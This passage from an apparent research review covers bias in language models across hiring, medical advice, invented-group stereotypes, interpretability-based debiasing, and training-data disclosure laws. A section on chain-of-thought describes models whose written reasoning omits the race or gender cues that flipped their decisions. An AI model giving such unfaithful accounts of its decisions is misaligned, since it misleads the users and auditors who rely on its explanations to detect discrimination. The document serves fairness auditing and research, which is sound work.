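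The next table uses the regression weights for the ten pairs. The first two rows show how often a candidate from the group would be chosen over an otherwise identical candidate from outside it, where 50% is equal treatment. The last two rows give the same effects as months of additional work experience.

| | Women | Black candidates | Disabled candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning, before post-training | 50.6% | 50.5% | 49.1% |
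| Chance of winning, after post-training | 53.2% | 52.4% | 47.8% |
| Equivalent work experience, before | +3.3 months | +2.4 months | −4.4 months |
| Equivalent work experience, after | +3.8 months | +2.9 months | −2.6 months |

Wang and colleagues conclude that post-training amplified all three effects, by 396% for women, 413% for Black candidates and 152% for disabled candidates. The first two rows support this, but the last two give a different impression. The pretrained models hardly used the résumés and chose almost at random. Post-training made them respond more strongly to everything, including each qualification, whose weights rose by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, the weights on gender and race rose only a little, and the weight on disability fell somewhat.

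Both descriptions are correct, but they suggest different causes. The actual choices affect applicants, and post-training made them more unequal. But the preferences already pointed the same way in the pretrained models, so post-training may have strengthened an existing tendency instead of creating a new one. Itzhak and colleagues found a similar pattern with cognitive biases.

The models' choices differ sharply from those of human employers. In a review of 169 experiments, employers responded positively to Black applicants 32% less often than to equally qualified others, and to disabled applicants 41% less often. They favoured women by 4%. The comparison is only approximate because the tasks differed. Employers decided whether to call back realistic applicants and usually judged race from a name, while the models were given an explicit statement and had to pick one of two candidates.

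That explicit statement probably also explains why these results seem to contradict the dialect tests. A model that has learned not to disadvantage people labelled Black may still give a lower score to a cover letter in African American English. An application that states the applicant is Black and includes a letter in the dialect could trigger both effects. It is unclear which would be stronger, because the hiring study used standard English throughout.

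The preferences also depended on what the résumé contained. Post-trained models gave more credit for general skills to women, Black candidates and disabled candidates than to others with the same skills. When the résumé listed no work experience, all three groups fared worse relative to other candidates. The models still favoured women, but the disability penalty rose from about 7% to 11%. The penalty was also larger in occupations where more disabled people work. Wang and colleagues interpret the models' behaviour as filling gaps in information with assumptions about a group, as human evaluators often do.

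To find out why disability was different, the researchers examined Olmo 3's 110,295 safety training examples. Of these, 5.8% mentioned gender, 5.1% mentioned race and 4.6% mentioned disability. The difference was larger among examples that argued for a group's equality, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. A shortage of such examples could explain why post-training did not help disabled candidates as it helped the others. But with only three groups, disability could have ranked last by chance. The counts of equality examples would also predict a larger effect for race than for gender, and the opposite occurred. Retraining the model with more examples about disability would test the explanation properly.

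The researchers also measured how the labels affected Olmo 3's internal computations. A model processes text in successive layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers. They changed one candidate's label, for example from "no disability" to "disability", and calculated for each layer

(numbers after the change − numbers before) · (direction for answer "1" − direction for answer "2").

A label's effect is positive if it pushes the model towards choosing the labelled candidate. Averaged over 1,770 pairs, this effect changed little with post-training in the early layers. By the last layer, post-training had shifted it by +0.267 for women and +0.440 for Black candidates, but by −0.083 for disabled candidates.

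These measurements show that the difference develops in the later layers, but they are weaker evidence about its cause. The last layer determines the answer, so a measurement there largely repeats the model's choice. In earlier layers, the method detects only information that already points towards one of the two answers, so it could miss a label that the model stores in some other way.

Since every post-trained model favoured women and nearly all favoured Black candidates, employers who switch suppliers may get much the same bias. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) studied this risk by comparing hiring decisions across models. Systemic exclusion rates, which measure how often applicants are shut out across the market, ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the demographic group. The study attributes the shared biases to common training data and similar post-training. This agrees with the theory's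 fifth prediction, though the hiring decisions were simulated.

### Outdated medicine and labels on patients

Medicine provides the clearest example of misused data. Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the United States, patients can generally start collecting waiting time for a kidney transplant when the estimate is 20 or lower. A Black patient whose result would otherwise be 18 would get

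18 × 1.159 = 20.9

and have to wait until the disease got worse. In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended a formula without race, but the older one remains in countless textbooks, papers and websites.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions about medical formulas that adjust for race and about false beliefs concerning race. They asked each question five times. All four models sometimes repeated race-based medicine. For example, when asked about kidney function, some justified the adjustment for race with the claim that Black people have more muscle. The answers also varied between repetitions, so a doctor who checked a model once might have got a correct answer and then trusted a later one that was wrong.

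The old texts accurately describe what doctors used to do, and a historian would need them, but they do harm when a model treats them as current advice. A quality filter would not help, because such filters are designed to keep texts like medical textbooks. The study's questions were openly about race instead of changing a label, so they tested the models' knowledge and not their treatment of patients. The training data for the four models is secret, so the link to particular texts is an inference, though a very plausible one. All four models are also out of date, and later ones may have learned from the publicity about these errors.

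Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) ran a matched-case test in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They took 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, and gave nine models several versions of each case, with the same symptoms but different descriptions of the patient, including one version with no description. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers about matters such as urgency, tests and treatment.

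The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients described as having a high income, and often recommended basic tests or none for those with low or middle incomes.

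Extra care can do harm, since unnecessary procedures carry risks and unnecessary psychiatric referrals can be demeaning. Some differences in care might be reasonable. For instance, a doctor may keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because the patient has nowhere to recover. But it is hard to think of a medical reason why a higher income should lead to more scans for the same symptoms. A model could have learned this pattern from real medical records, because patients with more money do get more scans. It would then be accurately reproducing an unequal health system, a problem that Weidinger and colleagues distinguished from gaps in the data.

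Removing the label may not be enough here either. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts, for instance by adding typing errors, hesitant wording or slang. The changes made four models 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to care for themselves at home. The models also made more mistakes with women's messages, even after the researchers removed explicit references to gender. People who write less standard English would be more likely to get such advice, so a model could treat them worse without any information about their background.

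### New stereotypes about invented groups

The biases described so far could all have come from what people wrote about the groups or from post-training examples. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago tested whether models can also discriminate between groups with no such history. In a game that earlier researchers had run with people, a model assigned candidates to jobs and learned after each decision whether the hire had succeeded. The candidates belonged to four invented ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and all were equally likely to succeed in every job.

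The 15 models nevertheless began to sort the groups into different jobs, more strongly than the human players had. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, sorted them most strongly. Within a model family, newer and larger models with better reasoning were more biased.

A simple example shows how this can happen without any prejudice at the start. Suppose that every candidate has an 80% chance of succeeding as a doctor, and an employer tries one candidate from each group. The chance that at least one of the four fails is

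1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%.

Suppose the Tufa doctor fails and the Aima doctor succeeds. An employer who wants the best result next time will choose another Aima. That choice is sensible given the evidence so far, but it means no Tufa gets a second chance, so the employer never discovers that Tufa doctors are just as good. This shuts the Tufa out of medicine without hurting the company, whose success rate stays at 80%.

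In decision theory, this is known as the trade-off between *exploiting* an option that has worked and *exploring* others. The researchers suggest that stronger models explore less because they draw more precise conclusions from past results. A weaker model that chooses partly at random explores more, which happens to make its decisions fairer.

The experiment shows that removing every stereotype from the training text would not be enough to prevent discrimination. Training may still have contributed, because it taught the models to treat an ethnic label as useful for predicting job performance. A control that used shirt colours or meaningless codes as the groups would show how much that matters. Some models may also have read about the earlier game, which used the same group names, but this would hardly explain why a group's early failures counted against it.

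The result applies mainly to systems that learn from their own decisions, such as an assistant that keeps notes on past hires or a model that a company retrains on its personnel records. A model that scores each résumé in a new session has no earlier results to generalise from. An employer whose system does keep such records could reserve some places for candidates the model would not have chosen, which would at least produce the evidence needed to correct the model. The employer would lose little by doing this if the groups are equally good, as they were in the game.

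## Tests of what models say about their decisions and what their internals show

A matched-case test requires running a model many times on altered copies of the same application. A recruiter or doctor usually sees a single answer, perhaps with reasons. If those reasons always mentioned race or gender when these had affected the answer, reading them would be a much easier way to detect discrimination.

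Many models write step-by-step reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that models can give stereotyped answers and justify them with reasoning that does not mention the stereotype. Researchers call such reasoning *unfaithful* because it leaves out something that affected the answer. The term does not imply that the model intends to deceive anyone.

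### Searching for influences that the reasoning omits

Most tests for unfaithful reasoning start from a list of groups that the researchers have chosen. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this choice as well. Their method has four steps:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten clusters and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and lists features that might affect a decision, such as gender, tone or fluency in Spanish.
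2. Another model rewrites each application in two versions, one with more of the feature and one with less. A third model checks that nothing else relevant has changed. This check eliminated 42% of the proposed features. The test of elite universities failed, for example, because the rewriting had also turned a bachelor's degree into a shorter associate degree.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and the researchers count the pairs in which its decision flips.
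4. A further model reads the reasoning in the flipped pairs and judges whether it cites the feature as a factor.

Suppose that a model decides on 1,000 pairs. In 70 of them it accepts only the woman, and in 30 only the man. The effect is (70 − 30) ÷ 1,000, or 4 percentage points. If gender made no difference, flips in either direction would be equally likely. The researchers tested this with a statistic that in its simplest form is

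(70 − 30)² ÷ (70 + 30) = 16,

and a value this large would occur by chance about once in 16,000 tests. They set a strict threshold because they were testing dozens of features at once. They counted an effect as hidden if the reasoning cited the feature in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which newer versions have since replaced. The models assessed 1,336 résumés for a software engineering job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table shows the hidden effects of gender and of race or ethnicity, all of which favoured women or minority applicants.

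| Task | Models with a hidden preference for women | Size, in points | Models with a hidden preference for minority applicants | Size, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Loans | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 | 2 of 7 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Admissions | 3 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 | 4 of 7 | 2.6–5.8 |

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed a student with perfect grades and a mediocre score of 1130 on the SAT, an American admissions test. The model rejected the student when he was named Christopher, with reasoning that the score was a "significant hurdle", but admitted the student when she was named Christina, with reasoning that the score might not fully reflect her potential. Someone who read only one of these explanations would find it reasonable.

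A single flip proves little, however, because a model may decide differently on an identical application. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found that adding demographic cues to CVs changed shortlists about as much as running the model again. In the example with 100 flips, chance could explain 60, with 30 in each direction, leaving 40 attributable to gender. If the reasoning cited gender in 25 of those 40, that would be only 25% of all flips, so the effect would still count as hidden even though the reasoning usually cited gender when it mattered. The actual rates were often far below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for minority applicants 6 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the flipped pairs.

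Arcuschin and colleagues regard their effects as lower bounds because the strict threshold excludes borderline cases. The number of biases they found is probably a lower bound, but the sizes probably are not. When a test can barely detect an effect, the estimates that pass are more likely to be ones that chance has inflated.

The effects go in the same direction as in most recent tests with explicit labels or names. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected. Wang and colleagues' experiment provides some support for this, since preferences for women and Black candidates grew after post-training. But testing one software engineering job cannot show whether the same models would favour men as truck drivers.

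The automated search also found influences that an audit of race and gender would have missed. One model, QwQ-32B, accepted candidates 4 points more often if their résumés mentioned fluent Spanish, which the job did not require. To check whether other languages had the same effect, the researchers tested Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German made little difference and the results for Mandarin were mixed. This suggests that Spanish acted partly as a sign of ethnicity, although these smaller tests did not meet the study's threshold for significance.

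Whether a model disclosed an influence also depended on the task. Three models favoured loan applicants with better English by 2 to 5 points, mostly without citing the applicants' English. In a separate hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the reasoning cited it 79% of the time. An auditor who finds that a model discloses the influence of language in hiring therefore cannot assume that it will do so as often for loans.

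### What it means when a model mentions race

Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographics much more openly than the other models. In the admissions task, its reasoning cited the applicant's apparent racial minority status in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1 and 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Grok inferred race from names and treated diversity as an advantage, although the instructions had not asked for this. For loan applications, it sometimes noted a person's background and added that this was irrelevant.

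Grok's frequent mentions of these features make its reasoning more useful to an auditor, but they don't establish how biased Grok is. To save money, the method drops a feature before testing it if the model cites it in more than 30% of ordinary responses. In the admissions task, this removed 87% of the features for Grok. Arcuschin and colleagues write that the underlying biases still exist, but they did not measure how those features affected Grok's decisions. A statement that race is irrelevant also counts as a mention, whether or not it is true.

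Training a model to reason also did not make it more likely to disclose what influenced its decisions. The researchers compared QwQ-32B, which its developers had trained to reason at length, with an ordinary assistant built from the same pretrained model. Each had three hidden biases in the loan task. In earlier work that they cite, by contrast, reasoning models acknowledged the influence of planted hints 59% of the time and other models only 7%. A hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" is easy to mention because it is in the prompt, while an association learned from millions of documents does not appear there.

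Asking models for reasons does not reliably reduce bias. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning widened the gap in forced choices, and in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, asking for a rationale when models compared two résumés moved 12 of 18 models further from equal treatment. The tone of the reasons may not help a reader detect bias. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), five models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male version of an application, but the sentiment of their rationales hardly differed between the two versions. Sentiment is a crude measure, but a manager skimming the rationales for hostile remarks would make much the same check.

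### Passing direct tests and failing indirect ones

Asking a model directly is an even simpler check than reading its reasoning, and models often pass. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024, later published in *PNAS*) found that GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of the ambiguous questions in BBQ. The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a task based on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair groups with words.

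A model received a shuffled list of words and had to write one of two group labels next to each. The score is

(share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1,

which runs from −1 to 1. In one response, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for a score of 1.

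The eight models showed significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. Some of the highest scores may exaggerate racial bias, because "black" and "dark" have negative meanings in English unrelated to people. Using African and Arab names instead weakened the bias but did not eliminate it. The task is also a forced choice, so even a weak association could determine the model's choice for every word.

Bai and colleagues therefore also tested decisions. A model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate and then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the white candidate for the executive job. Across the eight models, the decisions disadvantaged marginalised groups on average, though the bias was weaker than in the word task. Larger models were more biased in the word task but not in the decisions, so a model with strongly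 biased word associations does not necessarily make equally unfair decisions.

These results resemble those of the dialect tests, in which models that described Black people favourably still penalised speakers of African American English. They also show the limits of one possible remedy, asking the model to criticise its own answer. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, after giving biased word associations, immediately pointed out the bias when asked a follow-up question. This could help users who think to ask, but a model might also report bias after a fair answer. Its self-criticism is therefore useful only if it reports bias more often after biased answers than after fair ones.

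### Preferences behind a refusal

Models also decline many questions about groups, which can make them look fair. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models for biases that these refusals can hide. For each question, they named a role, such as a promotable employee or a healthcare scammer, and asked which of ten groups was most likely to fit it. One model, Llama 2 13B, refused more than 82% of the questions.

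When the researchers stopped the models from refusing, all ten chose some groups much more often than others. Asked which prisoner was likely to reoffend, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Black" 460% more often than if it had chosen evenly among ten racial groups. This works out at

10% × (1 + 4.6) = 56%

of its answers. Another model, from the Qwen family, disproportionately named Muslims in connection with terrorism. Post-training had taught these models to withhold such answers without removing the associations behind them.

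Stopping a model from refusing could itself distort its preferences. Himelstein and colleagues checked for this with BBQ, and the bias scores of Llama 3.1 8B barely changed. The forced choice in every question is a bigger limitation, because it can exaggerate a slight preference. A refusal also prevents the harm an answer would have done. These associations matter more if they affect decisions the model does not refuse to make. The researchers consider this possible but did not test it.

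### Finding race and gender in a model's activations

If a model's answers and reasoning don't mention that a person's group influenced a decision, researchers can look for that influence in the model's activations. Yahia and colleagues used activation patching to show that activations can carry a stereotype. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried to remove the influence of race and gender from hiring decisions.

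The researchers first had models screen 111 real résumés with altered names. Instructions not to discriminate kept the racial gap in interview rates below 2 percentage points in four open models. The researchers then added ordinary details, such as the company's name, location and culture. When they used details from Meta's careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates under the same instructions. In three commercial models, the gap stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the page's remarks about diversity.

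The gap disappeared when the researchers asked those commercial models to reason before answering, but it returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any reasoning that mentioned race or gender. The researchers separately tested Claude Sonnet 4's built-in reasoning. They examined 63 résumés on which the decision had flipped, and the reasoning never acknowledged the applicant's group.

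To find a direction for race, Karvonen and Marks ran a model on short, artificial texts about white and Black people. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, the difference gave them a direction *u* of length 1. An applicant's activations, *v*, have a position along this direction, *v* · *u*. Let *b* be the point halfway between the two groups' average positions. The edit is

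new *v* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) × *u*.

Suppose that texts about white people average 3 along this direction and texts about Black people average 1, so *b* is 2. The edit moves an applicant at 2.8 down by 0.8 and one at 1.1 up by 0.9, so both end up at 2. Everything at right angles to *u* stays the same, which should ideally include the applicant's qualifications. The researchers did the same for gender and applied both edits to every token at every layer.

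Moving every applicant to the midpoint rather than to zero matters because zero may be far from neutral, and no applicant in this example is near it. When the researchers deleted the component along *u*, which sets it to zero, the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gap to nearly zero in all four open models in the setting based on Meta. In two harder settings, it reduced gaps of up to 7.6 points to less than 2.5. In one of these, the résumés signaled race by college instead of by name, mentioning an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard University, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but an edit based on race would not have closed the gap if prestige had been the whole cause.

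### How far editing solves the problem

The result suggests that internal opacity is partly solvable. Karvonen and Marks found the part of the calculation that carried information about race or gender, and checked with matched cases that changing it made the decisions more equal. They did not need to understand the whole calculation to do this.

However, making the edit requires access to the activations. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could edit only the open models. An employer that rents a commercial model likewise depends on the developer to make the edit. Arcuschin and colleagues' method needs only inputs and outputs, so an employer could at least use it to detect a problem. Rejected applicants can't even run the matched cases.

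Evidence is mixed on whether an edit carries over to new settings. Karvonen and Marks derived their directions from artificial texts and used them successfully on real résumés. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Gemma admitted 26% more white than Black applicants to universities, whereas the larger models favored Black applicants.

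Nguyen and Tan looked for a *race subspace*, a set of directions that together encode race. They swapped part of the activations between two applicants and searched for the part that changed the decision in the same way as swapping their names. Averaging this part across applicants reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%. The subspace they found for admissions also worked for hiring, but it could fail when they rearranged the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race explicitly. The two studies used different models and methods, so it is unclear why only one of the edits carried over reliably. An employer would have to repeat the matched-case test whenever it changed its prompt.

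Instructions were even less reliable in these small models. An instruction not to discriminate more than doubled Gemma's hiring bias. When told that demographics must not influence the decision, Gemma rejected every candidate, which reduced its bias score to zero because all groups had the same rejection rate.

Medicine is a harder case, because race can be relevant to some clinical questions and not to others. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second model that breaks activations into thousands of features. In two Gemma 2 models, they found a feature that was active on "African American" but also on words about cocaine and imprisonment. When they strengthened it, the share of patients whom the models judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 and 80 percentage points. None of the models' explanations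 gave race as a reason. Strengthening the feature may have added an association with crime as well as race, so these figures do not measure the effect of race alone.

Removing the feature worked best on a simple task. Before any change, 88% of the cocaine users in the smaller model's invented case histories were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and removing the feature lowered it to 46%. On more realistic tasks with patients' notes, removing the feature did not reliably reduce bias.

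The loss of accuracy also varies. After the edits by Karvonen and Marks, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small and 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two Gemma 3 models. Overall acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points where there had been no bias to remove. Neither measure shows whether the edited models still picked the best candidates. Some loss may be unavoidable where group membership is correlated with useful information. For example, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests how well biographies still predict people's professions after gender is removed, and treats removing gender and keeping useful information as a trade-off.

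An edit also covers only the groups that someone has labeled. Karvonen and Marks edited a Black–white direction and a male–female direction, which might not reduce bias against older or disabled applicants. Searching a model's activations also does not always reveal bias. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how strongly models represented job candidates as experts and found no significant difference by race or gender, either in this measure or in hiring rates.

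### Whether opacity also produces bias

These experiments provide good evidence that a model's opacity hides bias. A model can seem fair from its answers to direct questions, its refusals or its written reasoning, even when a matched-case test shows that it isn't. The evidence that opacity causes bias is much weaker. The editing experiments show that information about race and gender inside a model can cause unequal decisions, but they don't show that the difficulty of reading this information causes them.

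Opacity might still contribute during post-training if raters see one answer at a time, because they cannot tell how the model would have treated another applicant. To test this, researchers could post-train two copies of the same model, showing raters single answers for the first copy and matched pairs for the second, with the same total number of answers. If the first copy then made more unequal decisions, the raters' inability to see the bias would have contributed to it.

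## Surveys of disclosure, and whether openness reduces discrimination

Internal opacity would remain even if companies published everything they know about their models. Data opacity and deployment opacity depend much more on what companies choose to disclose, or what the law makes them disclose.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies' disclosures since 2023. Their third and latest report, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a company's main model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use.

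Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. Companies earn points for disclosing information, regardless of what it shows. For example, a company would earn the point for language composition by revealing that 99% of its text was in English.

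The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69, but this exaggerates the decline. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, which earned just 86 points between them. Without these companies, the average would have been

(13 × 40.69 − 86) ÷ 9 = 49.

Some companies became more secretive. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, 2025). The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

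Companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data, earning only 15% of the available points. The five indicators cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether outsiders have access to it, and whether someone could reproduce it. Half of the points earned were for size, which reveals little about discrimination. On the other four indicators, IBM earned all four points, and the other 12 companies together earned one of a possible 48. None of the indicators covers dialects or which groups wrote the text, although an outsider with access to the data could investigate both.

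Releasing a model's parameters does not solve this problem. Among the companies that do so, IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs scored 66, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Deployment opacity is also widespread. Companies earned 25% of the points for data about usage, and none gave detailed figures on how much people use its main model. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, said they lack usage data from the organisations that use their models. A developer may therefore not know that an employer is using its model to rank applicants, and the applicants may not know which model ranked them.

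Published test results do not make up for the missing information. Only four of the 13 companies earned the point for testing their model's risks before release and publishing the results when they released it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), there is no standardised data for tracking progress on fairness over time.

### What the law makes developers publish

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since January 2026. The summary covers, among other things, where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer processed it. Developers do not have to state which groups or dialects the data represents. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings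 from OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions without details of particular datasets.

The European Union's AI Act also requires a public summary of training content, which must follow an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists non-discrimination among the summary's purposes. The summary is meant to help a company building a product on a model assess how diverse the training data is and take precautions if necessary.

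However, the template collects little of the information such a company would need. For text, a developer ticks one of three size ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The largest dataset in the middle range could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The Commission does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources, partly to protect trade secrets. It does ask for a summary of the most relevant websites crawled, drawn from the top 10% by amount of content.

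The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, while providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the delay does not affect these powers.

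Companies were slow to comply. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only five summaries, none from a major developer (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). By early December, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had listed 80 on its *GPAI Training Transparency* page, including summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The lab provisionally listed another 46 models whose summaries it could not find.

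More summaries have not necessarily brought much more information. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026), the lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. The best grades in its December table went mostly to small or publicly funded European projects, such as Pleias and Switzerland's Apertus. The lab grades how clear, complete and useful each summary is, but the grades can't establish whether the summary describes the data accurately.

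### Looking for skewed data in an actual summary

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and dated 2 September. The table compares what it discloses with the information a reader would need to find some of the problems described in earlier sections.

| What a reader would need to know | What the summary provides |
|---|---|
| How much text is in each language | "Strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of EU and other languages |
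| How much is in particular dialects, or by or about particular groups | Nothing |
| Which sites supplied the most text | Kinds of site, such as legal resources and "region-specific portals" |
| What the filters removed | Text was "filtered for quality and safety" |
| How much text other models wrote | The names of three earlier OpenAI models, but no amount |
| Who wrote the examples for later training | OpenAI, its vendors and "experienced professionals" |

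A reader could not detect under-representation or skewed filtering from this summary. It could still be accurate if OpenAI's filter had cut the share of African American English as sharply as FineWeb-Edu's appears to have. The summary also states that the data "aims to provide broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage". The same sentence appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* and its *GPT-5.5* equivalent, so comparing the three does not show whether coverage improved.

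The disclosure about model-written text is probably the most useful for this purpose. It confirms that OpenAI trains new models partly on the output of older ones, so biases could pass from the older models to the newer ones. But calculating the limit on this drift would require the amounts of human-written and model-written text, which the summary doesn't include.

A list of websites would help more, because researchers could download pages from the sites and estimate which dialects and groups the pages represent. The researchers still would not know how many of those pages remained after filtering, so a skewed filter could go undetected even if the developer followed the template closely.

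### What happened after companies were named in an audit

Better disclosure would matter most if it led companies to reduce discrimination. Some evidence suggests that public audits can have this effect, but it comes from audits of face-analysis software, not language models.

In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades tested how well software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ classified faces as male or female. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. All three products made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test for their 2019 study *Actionable Auditing* and added Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

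| Company | First audit | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | – | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit improved greatly, while the other two, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates similar to those found in the first audit. This suggests that the publicity helped, but there are no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so their software might have been improving too. The named companies also knew which test they had failed and could have focused on improving on similar photographs.

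The auditors needed permission to run the software, a test that separated the results by group, and the freedom to publish the companies' names. They did not need the companies' training data. If publicity caused the improvement, openness about results was enough in this case.

### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City tried to make this kind of publicity compulsory. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must post the results, including the ratios between groups' selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses, and tell applicants about the tool.

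For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check whether 391 employers had posted the audits and applicant notices required by the law. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell whether an employer uses no such tool, has decided the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

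Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason not to publish them. Suppose that 100 employers commission audits and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If those 40 decide that the law doesn't cover their tools and don't publish their audits, the public sees only the 60 that met the threshold.

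Enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. State auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

The study shows that a disclosure law achieves little if the organisations it covers can decide whether it applies to them. It could not test whether publishing audits reduces discrimination, because few employers published any and the study did not measure whom they hired.

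### Whether openness makes language models fairer

There appears to be no comparable before-and-after study of language models. Comparing open models with closed ones would not show whether openness reduces discrimination, because the two groups also differ in size, training and purpose.

Dialect tests give a reason to doubt that disclosure reduces discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues reported bias against African American English in 2024, yet a 2026 study found similar bias in newer models. The two studies used different tests, and the bias might have been worse without the publicity. Still, developers did not come as close to eliminating it as Microsoft did with its errors on darker-skinned women.

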